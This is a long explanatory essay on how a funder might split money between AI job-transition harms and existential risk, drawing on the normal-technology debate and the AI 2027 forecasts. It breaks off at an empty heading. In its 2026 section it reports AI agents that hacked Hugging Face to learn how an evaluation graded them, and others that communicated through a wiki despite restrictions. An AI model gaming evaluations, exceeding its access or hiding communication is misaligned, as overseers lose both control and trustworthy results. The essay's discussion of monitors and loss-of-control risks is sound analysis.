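# Priorities between medium-term transition problems and long-run existential risk from AI

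## What is being weighed, and over what period

Over the coming decades, artificial intelligence may put many people out of work, concentrate wealth and power, and weaken public institutions. Some researchers think it could also lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Governments, foundations and scientists have limited money and time for these problems, and they disagree about how to divide them. Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how capable AI will become, how soon, and how quickly society will adopt it.

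The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, has to weigh the two priorities within a single budget. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, announced at least $1 billion of spending over the following year on life sciences, jobs and economic impact, "AI resilience" and community programs. Jobs were only one of the four areas, although the headline of Beaty's March report, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026), tied the whole sum to lost work. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba, two of the foundation's leaders, have since committed an initial $250 million to AI's economic effects. The resilience program covers the safety of AI models, where the foundation's aim, according to its *Resilience in the age of AI*, is "to solidify humanity's control of the models we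 create".

Suppose a foundation has $100 million left for the year. It can spend the money on retraining and income support for workers displaced by AI, or on research into keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The right choice depends on what the two problems are, what the money would change, and which years the foundation is considering.

### The basic terms

A *transition problem* is a large social harm that arises while society adapts to AI and is not in itself permanent for society. Job loss is the usual example. *RAISE US* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft put money into a nonprofit that retrains American workers. The harm can still be permanent for individuals. A person who loses a career at fifty-five may never get it back, even if the labor market recovers within ten years.

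An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An example would be AI systems that take over the important decisions and that nobody can ever again correct or switch off. A depression, or a war that kills millions, is not an existential risk if societies rebuild afterward. Transition problems therefore differ from existential risks in whether humanity can recover, though some cases are hard to classify, such as a government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove.

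The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor coined the phrase *normal technology* for the view that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that its large effects will arrive over decades, as those of electricity and the internet did. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) offers this view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. A reader can accept the description and still doubt the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects because a new method has to become a product, people have to adopt the product, and firms and institutions have to reorganize around it. The last part of that process is *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through working life.

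Some readers took the word "normal" to mean mundane or predictable, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they meant neither. A normal technology can do a great deal of damage, and they pointed to two harms that surprised most observers: AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to feed in some users.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) defines *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans at virtually everything, and do so faster and more cheaply. It is a joint statement published in the magazine Asterisk, and its other signatories wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The statement's shorthand for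 strong AGI is "humans in the cloud". A system that an employer could put into any job, including those of the engineers who improve it, would qualify, but one that beat every mathematician at proving theorems and could not learn an unfamiliar office job would not.

The two sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it will not be one if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. This is because workers can usually move to another task when a machine takes over theirs, but strong AGI would by definition be better than they are at moving to new tasks. The boundary is somewhat blurry, however. The *AI 2027* side thinks AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so they think nobody could produce it in a laboratory alone,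 without long feedback from the real world.

### What it means to give something priority

"Priority" can refer to money, researchers' working years, legislation or public attention, and the same person may rank the problems differently for each. *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018) is an early example. Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, supported work on the risks of advanced AI but would have been glad to see the press stop covering superintelligence and cover present systems instead, because alarmist articles had annoyed many AI researchers and led some of them to dismiss the risks. On money, Krakovna saw two growing pools of funding with little overlap, because donors who cared about advanced AI would not otherwise have paid for work on algorithmic bias. That judgment was about donors in 2018 and does not apply to a foundation that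 pays for both from one fund.

For any of these resources, the useful comparison is between what the next unit of effort would achieve on each problem. This differs from comparing the total size of the problems, which people often treat as decisive. Let *H* be the total harm a problem is expected to cause, and let *f*(*x*) be the share of that harm that total spending of *x*, from all funders together, would prevent. The benefit of the spending is *H* × *f*(*x*). The benefit of one more dollar is *H* × *f*′(*x*), where *f*′(*x*) is the rate at which the prevented share grows at the present level of spending.

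Extra money can prevent more harm when spent on the smaller problem, as some invented numbers show. Suppose job displacement will cause 1,000 units of harm and loss of control an expected 200, after allowing for the chance that it never happens. If another $100 million would prevent 0.1% of the harm from displacement, that is 1 unit. If the same sum would prevent 2% of the expected harm from loss of control, that is 4 units, so control research should get the money although the problem is five times smaller. If it would prevent only 0.2%, or 0.4 units, the workers should get the money. Size still matters because it multiplies the other factors, and a large enough *H* can make even a tiny reduction worthwhile.

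The value of the next dollar also depends on what others have already spent. Constantin's report on the retraining nonprofit gives its size as $500 million in one place and $1 billion in another, and either figure is large enough to affect what a further $100 million for retraining could add. On the existential-risk side, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that lists loss of control among the dangers it works on, has made more than 570 grants under its program *Navigating Transformative AI*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that one grantee, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant, and that a further $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. If even a small part of that arrives, other donors' money for control research would probably buy less than it does now, because more money would be available for the same few researchers.

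Each extra dollar spent on a problem usually achieves less than the one before, so the best split often funds both problems. A funder moves money toward the better use until an extra dollar would do about as much good on either problem. There are exceptions, since half a safety law may achieve nothing and a research team too small to run its own experiments may achieve very little.

The numbers in this comparison are hard to estimate. Governments have run retraining schemes for decades and can measure whether participants find work. No one has yet observed whether strong AGI escapes human control, so any estimate of the share of that risk a grant removes rests on judgment. The comparison also needs a common scale for weighing lost careers against a small change in the chance of extinction, and reasonable people disagree about that scale. Some analysts avoid part of the difficulty with a break-even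 calculation, working out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the two options to have equal value.

### Four dimensions behind "near-term" and "long-term"

For years people in the field described the disagreement as one between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels run together several separate questions, and they pulled out four dimensions:

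- **Capabilities**: whether to study the AI systems of today or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts**: whether to look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty**: whether to work on problems that are fairly well understood or on more speculative ones.
- **Extremity**: whether to consider harms of every size or to put the largest first.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree, but only capabilities and impacts concern time. Certainty and extremity concern the nature of a harm, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as motives for choosing one subject over another.

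Two board members of the foundation with $100 million might both expect strong AGI in about 2045 and still vote differently. The first thinks nobody can yet say what such a system would be like, so control research done now would mostly not apply to it, and votes to help the displaced workers. The second agrees that the research is a gamble but votes to fund it because the possible loss is so extreme. A better forecast of the date would not resolve their disagreement, which is about certainty and how much weight to give the extremity of the possible loss.

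Prunkl and Whittlestone found the same confusion in a public exchange from 2016. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was close. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. The marginal comparison above uses those two quantities, and the date of superintelligence matters to it only by affecting them.

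Some people's rankings depend on how fast they expect AI to progress. Someone who expects very fast progress has reason to hurry with preparations that someone who expects slow progress can put off. Moral views can also settle the ranking without a forecast. A person who believes the worst-off should be helped first will probably prioritize fairness however capable AI becomes.

Separating capabilities from impacts also draws attention to the long-lasting effects of existing systems, a combination that the old labels hid. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could make inequality irreversible, and how applications that use large amounts of data are affecting privacy norms. They focused most of their own research on this area because others had neglected it.

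### How the medium term became a subject

*Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019) pointed to a neglected region between present harms and superintelligence, in which AI might transform societies while staying mostly under human control. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, took this up in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), which lists six ways to draw the boundaries: by calendar date, how feasible the AI is, how certain it is, its capability, the size of its impacts or urgency. Baum settled on a mixture, in which near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to deployment without major breakthroughs, long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI lies between the two.

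A definition of this kind does not correspond exactly to calendar dates. Baum's example is the B-52H bomber, which the US Air Force plans to fly into the 2050s. If engineers installed 2020 algorithms in it and never updated them, "near-term" AI would still be in use thirty years later.

Baum's main proposal, the medium-term AI hypothesis, is that there is an intermediate period that matters both to "presentists", who want attention on existing AI, and to "futurists", who want it on radically transformative AI. Presentists might care about this period because the problems they already work on will continue into it, and futurists might care because people will design and build long-term AI during it. The period could instead be a "dead zone" that interests neither group, because it is too uncertain for presentists and its AI is not transformative enough for futurists. Baum thought common ground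 was more likely if techniques and institutions change little over the medium term, and so less likely if that period is very long.

Baum found the strongest support in governance institutions, because bodies founded now may last until human-level AI arrives. For example, the permanent membership of the UN Security Council still reflects the outcome of the Second World War. Military interest in AI gave some support too, but Baum could not tell whether cooperation between AI projects or the incentives of companies did. Baum reasoned about what each camp *should* care about given its values, and did not ask people in either camp what they do care about.

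Narayanan and Kapoor are one real example from the presentist side. Their earlier project, *AI Snake Oil*, covered AI's present and near-term effects. In the September 2025 guide, they announced that they would spend more of their time on the medium-term future, and they renamed their newsletter to match. They also limited how far ahead they would look, writing that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

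Writers on the medium term use the phrase for different periods. Prunkl and Whittlestone's example of medium-term research looks five to ten years ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor think in decades, and "the coming few decades" is the most convenient general meaning. Baum's medium term ends when human-level AI appears, so it has no fixed length. In the joint statement of November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. If they are right, the medium term in Baum's sense will be over within about a decade, and a retraining program that takes fifteen years to produce results would finish under conditions it was not designed for.

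## The case for putting transition problems first

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for putting transition problems first with an account of how a new technology comes to affect people, which they set out in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and restated that September. If they are right about the pace of change, a retraining program that takes fifteen years to produce results is still worth starting, because much of AI's effect on work will come later than that.

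### From a new method to a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes that people often lump together as AI progress. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* turns them into products. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, a team or a firm to use a product. *Diffusion* can require professions to change their habits and legislatures to change the law. They accept that methods can improve suddenly, but they doubt that products, adoption and diffusion can keep up.

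Narayanan and Kapoor next argued that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. In the restatement, they called this causal account the core of their thesis. On this account, many steps separate a better model from a changed society, so individuals, institutions and governments have many chances to intervene and can worry less about how quickly capabilities grow. They thought this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, and it cannot remove them by redesigning itself.

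One of their examples is a tool that Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to catch early. The invention was machine learning, which can find patterns in large numbers of patient records. Epic turned it into a product that seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests. When hospitals adopted the tool, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and flooded physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In testing, the model could therefore rely on a doctor's diagnosis, which isn't yet available when a warning would be useful.

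Patients were at risk only once hospitals relied on the tool, and several parties could have acted before then. Epic could have checked each input for information from the future. A regulator could have demanded results from outside hospitals. A hospital could have run the tool silently for a few months and compared its warnings with what happened to patients. After adoption, doctors could still overrule it.

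A far more capable model might avoid the antibiotics error, but each hospital would still have to find out whether the model works on its own patients, decide who answers an alert at three in the morning and settle who is liable for a missed case. Diffusion consists of these changes, and a software update does not make them.

The example also complicates the thesis, because the tool reached patients despite all these chances to intervene. A long causal chain gives people opportunities to prevent harm, but someone has to notice them and have a reason to use them.

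Products also improve through use, so they develop more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data. This took more than two decades because cars could not safely learn from millions of failures, as a game-playing program can. Much of what professionals know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry and sometimes in each firm. This explains why there is a delay, but estimating its length requires evidence on actual adoption.

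### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to anyone who accepts all of this but still fears an AI that is cleverer than everyone. They argue that society should focus on *power*, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. People today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

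Narayanan and Kapoor break the feared path to catastrophe into two steps. Growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and that power then leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent a very capable system from becoming powerful, so they concentrate on *alignment*, which means trying to ensure that a system acts as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to increase indefinitely, but they want to keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. For example, an AI might manage payments better than any banker, but it can empty the accounts only if it has the authority, or finds a way, to move money without limit.

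Most of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for controlling AI come from ordinary engineering. Under the security principle of "least privilege", a program gets only the access its task requires. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, monitors can alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor think much less of having a person approve every action, because the person tends to start approving actions without checking them, or a competitor drops the requirement. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control.

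This argument depends on people with AI tools staying roughly level with AI acting alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this does not hold in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they predict that few important tasks will be like chess. For example, they do not expect AI to do much better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A wide AI lead on either task would count against their view.

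Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to drive most of the investment in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This argument is convincing while errors are frequent. As errors become rarer, a firm may see human supervision as a cost that its competitors have already cut, even if the remaining errors are very serious. The argument would then depend mainly on regulation, which they also support.

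### The harms that come first if AI is normal

The harms that Narayanan and Kapoor call systemic go beyond the immediate effects of any one AI system. Their list includes entrenched bias and discrimination, massive job losses in specific occupations, worse working conditions, inequality and concentrated power. It also includes the erosion of social trust, a polluted information environment, the decline of the free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule.

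In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if AI is normal technology, "these risks become far more important than the catastrophic ...". The catastrophic risks they meant are accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (an AI acting against the intentions of its developer or user). They did not claim that the same ranking holds if AI is not normal. They gave no probability that AI is normal technology, and described their picture of the future as the median outcome.

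The ranking is based on what causes the harms. In a loss of control, an AI does something that nobody responsible for it wanted. Systemic harms arise when people and organizations use AI to advance their own interests, so they can occur even when the technology works perfectly. An employer may use AI to push down wages, or a government may use it to watch its opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor compare these harms with those of the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urbanization with harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality. They regard systemic harms as extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

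The source of a harm also affects who has a reason to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor found that market success among self-driving car companies had followed safety quite closely. Waymo, the most cautious of the four companies they compared, had the best safety record. Cruise lost its license and was heading for closure, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think poor safety helped cause these failures. Social media developed differently, because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow to act.

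Inequality and lost trust look more like the harms of social media than like a car crash, because no single product failure causes them and no company loses its license over them. Companies already have some incentive to prevent accidents but less to prevent these harms, which gives governments and foundations a further reason to work on them.

"Far more important" is mainly a claim about *H*, the total harm, so it does not settle where the foundation should spend the next dollar of its remaining $100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor also address what spending can achieve. They think trying to build models that nobody can misuse is unlikely to succeed. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from *phishing*, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing a password. Email filters, browser protections and staff training can stop the phishing without relying on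 the model to detect it.

They left military AI out of the analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large omission from a ranking of dangers, and someone worried mainly about autonomous weapons cannot adopt the ranking as it stands. Their low ranking of catastrophic misalignment also depends on their view that the risk is speculative and that further research might show it to be zero.

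### Why they recommend resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the social effects of AI to surprise everyone, themselves included. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who tried in 2021 to predict what AI would be like in 2026. By September 2025 his technical predictions looked remarkably accurate, but he conceded that his predictions about society had mostly been wrong even in direction. Many observers had also expected AI to disrupt elections on a large scale, which had not happened by then. A policy designed around one predicted harm may therefore protect people against the wrong thing.

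Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose *resilience*, which strengthens society's ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm. They take the term from Marchant and Stevens, who describe four approaches to governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution address dangers before anyone uses the technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor think both suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to identify in advance. Liability makes those responsible pay after harm occurs, but courts may struggle to establish what caused it, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. Resilience means preparing before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does.

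The policies they have in mind fall into four groups:

- **Social foundations**: protecting the free press, fair labor markets and other institutions that AI may weaken.
- **Capacity**: hiring technical experts into government, requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, funding research on AI risks and improving public understanding of AI.
- **Warning and defense**: building early-warning systems, requiring reports of harmful incidents, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders, such as software developers, to use AI.
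- **Decentralization**: promoting competition and open models, and spreading oversight across several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the policies on foundations, capacity, and warning and defense "no regret" because the policies would help no matter what AI turns out to be. They admit that decentralization could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they recommend it cautiously, with readiness to reverse course. They reject the opposite approach, nonproliferation, which limits who may build or hold powerful AI.

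"AI as Normal Technology" presented resilience mainly as protection against catastrophes. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they should have been clearer about its role in addressing more diffuse harms. The essay did propose some direct remedies for such harms: stronger safety nets, compensation for people who lose out from automation, and taxes on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. A foundation that followed their advice would probably fund some research on AI risks as well as support for workers, because they count that research among the no-regret policies.

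The argument for resilience is most convincing for harms that a society can survive. A hospital can go back to paper records after a cyberattack and do better the next time. After extinction nobody is left to recover, and people who have permanently lost control of AI cannot apply what they have learned. Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's approach does help before harm occurs, since better-protected infrastructure makes a shock less likely to cause harm. Whether that is enough depends on how much power an AI system could gain before anyone noticed.

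### Accountability for systems already in use

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, reaches a similar ranking mostly without relying on a forecast. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (September 2025), Müller and Spielkamp write that the organization takes long-term risks seriously, including those from more powerful models, but they object to making AGI the center of the debate while existing systems lack adequate rules.

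Müller and Spielkamp direct much of their criticism at longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. They also criticize effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. They describe longtermism more strongly, as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. On that version, even a 1% chance of affecting a nearly unlimited number of future people outweighs anything that happens only to people alive now. They answer that the 1% is usually a matter of opinion. Researchers who survey scientists about when human-level AI will arrive are collecting personal judgments, not frequencies they can observe, as they could by tossing a coin.

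Another objection starts from Müller and Spielkamp's view that gains elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. Suppose a welfare office's algorithm wrongly cuts off some families because of their nationality. An expected-value calculation would treat this as a small harm that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh. Adding everything up on one scale therefore assumes that rights violations can be outweighed in this way, although the method looks neutral.

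They also think that the companies building AI benefit from talk of superintelligence. A company can present itself as responsible by funding research on future systems, which is much easier than being answerable for the effects of its present products. When executives treat AGI as inevitable, public debate shifts to how to align it, and fewer people ask who should build which systems and under what constraints.

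Müller and Spielkamp, like Narayanan and Kapoor, reject the idea that technology develops along a fixed path and distrust numerical estimates of AI catastrophe. But Narayanan and Kapoor rank systemic harms first because of how they expect AI to spread. Evidence of very fast diffusion could overturn that ranking, and their conditional claim would no longer apply if strong AGI arrived in 2030. Müller and Spielkamp's rights argument does not depend on the speed of AI, so even then AlgorithmWatch would still want someone held accountable for the welfare algorithm.

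Their practical emphasis also differs. Narayanan and Kapoor generally want control of AI to be as decentralized as possible, resting with the people and organizations that use it. AlgorithmWatch focuses on imbalances of power between companies, governments and the people affected. It develops tools for assessing how a system affects fundamental rights. It has also tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in German regional elections, where they failed to recognize and protect regional candidates.

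Müller and Spielkamp give too little support for some of their claims. They say that longtermist causes receive "outsized resources" and cite $336 million from one large funder for AI safety research, but they give no comparable figure for work on accountability. They also suggest that rights violations could erode democracy and leave society too divided to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and they concede that empirical research is needed to support the claim that longtermists undervalue such routes.

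The criticism of calculations about future generations does not answer one argument for taking existential risk seriously. If AI might kill people alive today, the danger is serious regardless of the far future, and those deaths would violate the rights that AlgorithmWatch defends. The rights view allows work to prevent extinction, as long as that work doesn't neglect people's present rights.

### What changed in 2026

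Narayanan (2026) restated the normal-technology thesis in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on July 9, 2026. Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This was a change from ten months earlier, when Narayanan and Kapoor had treated self-improvement as something their framework already covered.

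The change is smaller than it looks, because Narayanan then argued that self-improvement would not suddenly put everyone out of work. In the keynote, he treated recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate developments, none of which implies any other. A company that announces recursive self-improvement might mean only that its model tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps those that work, or it might mean that AI has replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. Even in the second case, a new cancer drug would still need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and take ten to fifteen years.

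Clinical trials limit medicine from outside the laboratory, but some activities have no such external limit. An AI that writes software or searches for security flaws can test its work on a computer within seconds. The argument from external limits is therefore stronger for medicine than for cyberattacks, and many accounts of losing control of AI involve computer systems.

Narayanan also offered new evidence about why deployment is difficult. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks might handle the same 70% every time, so an employer can give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Both agents would get the same score on the usual benchmarks. Narayanan's team measured consistency, robustness to small changes, the ability to recognize mistakes and the severity of failures in models that three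 leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan expects AI to create some legal work as well as remove it. AI has made lawsuits much easier to file, and more lawsuits mean more work for lawyers, though Narayanan acknowledged that not everyone will like living in a more litigious society. Counting jobs is not enough to measure a transition, because lawyers could be fully employed while courts fall years behind and people with ordinary disputes wait longer for a decision.

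On loss of control, Narayanan thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, even if those systems were aligned. Some people who imagine this future focus on alignment, but in Narayanan's view the priority should be to prevent it through policy and politics. Narayanan expects this to be hard and does not think success is guaranteed.

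Two months later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, a response to a series of incidents at AI companies. They recount how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions or attacked a software repository. AI safety researchers largely saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan presented their view as a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities.

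These incidents are a problem for the claim that harm arises at deployment, because the agents attacked an outside company during testing, before any customer had used them. A defender of the claim could reply that an agent with internet access is in effect already deployed, and that stricter access limits might have stopped the attack. That reply is reasonable, but it puts one of the most important points of intervention inside the laboratory. The original essay treated the speed of development as largely irrelevant and looked for protection mostly at later stages.

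By October the thesis had reached a much wider audience. In *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of a New York Times podcast, Klein (2026) asked whether AI is more like electricity or the internet, or closer to an alien mind. Klein introduced Narayanan as arguing that AI resembles earlier technologies enough for society to have a road map already. The episode's title restates the 2025 essay's distinction between intelligence and power. During 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor kept the stages and their emphasis on human control, but Narayanan became more explicit about what could end the normal period.

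### The objection to the word "normal"

Some critics think the word "normal" hides how much Narayanan and Kapoor expect to change. The education-technology writer Audrey Watters rejected the word in a talk on November 23, and her *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) describes calling AI normal as at least a rhetorical choice. The label may well affect policy, since a legislator who knows only Narayanan and Kapoor's title could conclude that nothing urgent is happening.

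They expect most people's work to change greatly, and they compare this change to the shift from manual labor during the Industrial Revolution. Their list of systemic harms includes the decline of democracies. In the July keynote, Narayanan said that AI is a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and is nothing like a hammer or a toothbrush.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded part of the objection in September 2025, when they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" because they feared the plainer title would not show that they were offering an alternative to the belief that AI is an exception to everything people know about technology.

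Their reply clarifies what the word means, but the thesis alone does not support the ranking of harms. In the same article, they called the thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological, because its core is only the causal account of how AI affects society. The ranking also requires diffusion to be slow enough for people to adapt, and human control to hold while they do. Someone who agrees that AI affects society only through deployment, but expects most of that deployment within five years, has little reason to put transition problems first.

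## The case for putting existential risk first

There are two arguments for putting existential risk first, and writers on both sides often treat them as one. The *present-lives argument* counts only people alive today. The *future-generations argument* also counts everyone who could live later if humanity survives. Müller and Spielkamp's criticism of longtermism applies only to the future-generations argument.

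### People alive now

About 8 billion people are alive. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all of them, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, roughly as many as in the Second World War. People insure houses that will probably never burn down, and the same reasoning supports trying to prevent this catastrophe even if it is unlikely.

An AI takeover might leave most people alive. The expected number of deaths is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the share of people it would kill and by the world population of 8 billion. A 10% chance of a takeover that would kill one person in ten therefore means 80 million expected deaths.

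The foundation can compare these totals with the 10,000 workers it could retrain with its remaining $100 million, at $10,000 each. If spending the same sum on control research cut a 1% risk by one part in a thousand, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation. A cut of one part in 100,000 would save 800. A cut of one part in 100 million would save less than one life, and in that case the workers should get the money. The present-lives argument therefore holds only if research has some real effect on the risk, though the effect can be small.

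Each side considers its own problem neglected. Müller and Spielkamp complained that longtermist causes get too much money, but the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that extreme risks get too little attention. It estimates that papers at major AI conferences on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It also compares over 400 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft with perhaps 125 researchers working on extreme risks at all companies combined. The figure of 125 is a projection from a 2022 estimate, and new funding may have changed the ratio since.

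The argument also depends on dangerous AI arriving within the lifetimes of many people alive now. Most of today's population will probably still be alive in 2055, and almost none in 2150. Arrival in thirty years would therefore be soon enough to meet this condition, but arrival in five years would leave much less time to prepare.

### Why strong AGI might come soon

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues predicted in *AI 2027* (2025) that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Their main reason is recursive self-improvement. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expected such self-improvement to begin within two to ten years.

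Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion applies less to an AI company than to a hospital. An AI company can give its researchers a new model as soon as it is ready, faces little regulation, and employs people already skilled at using AI. If the acceleration happens there, it can be well under way before most industries have adopted the previous generation of models.

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. In response to the example of self-driving cars, the AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It attributes the cars' long delay to the amount of data present methods need, and says better methods may need less. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a teenager has already spent sixteen years moving around the world, but it does show that learning to drive does not have to take twenty years.

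The AI Futures Project also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting elections, because it sees no reason why human accuracy should be the limit. An observer in 1980 might have thought that professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and then did better still by combining many people's forecasts. The group concedes that forecasting may be closer to its limits than other fields are.

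Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have revised their dates several times. They chose 2027 for the scenario because it was their single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which each thought strong AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Larsen and Lifland. By November 2025, when Asterisk published the joint statement, the medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. The next month, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.

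In 2026 the forecasts moved back toward the present. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead also clarified that their forecasts assume developers go as fast as the technology allows.

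The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means an AI good enough that a company with it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be able to outperform top experts at virtually every task, which is close to strong AGI. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A year earlier, Kokotajlo and Lifland had agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

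The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings but thought people were drawing too much from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) pointed out that the findings concern the automation of AI research, and many people with long timelines already accept that AI research may speed up. They doubt that AI will then outperform experts in other fields, because an AI that is excellent at AI research may still lack the data it needs to do so. A laboratory can run thousands of training experiments in a week, but it has to wait two years to see how a company reorganization has turned out after two years.

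The medians moved two to four years later over seven months, and a year after that the group's forecasts had shifted much earlier. A funder should therefore not build a plan around any one of these dates. But the present-lives argument does not depend on an exact date, and after every revision the forecasts still gave a large chance of strong AGI within the lifetimes of people now alive.

### Why alignment might have to come first

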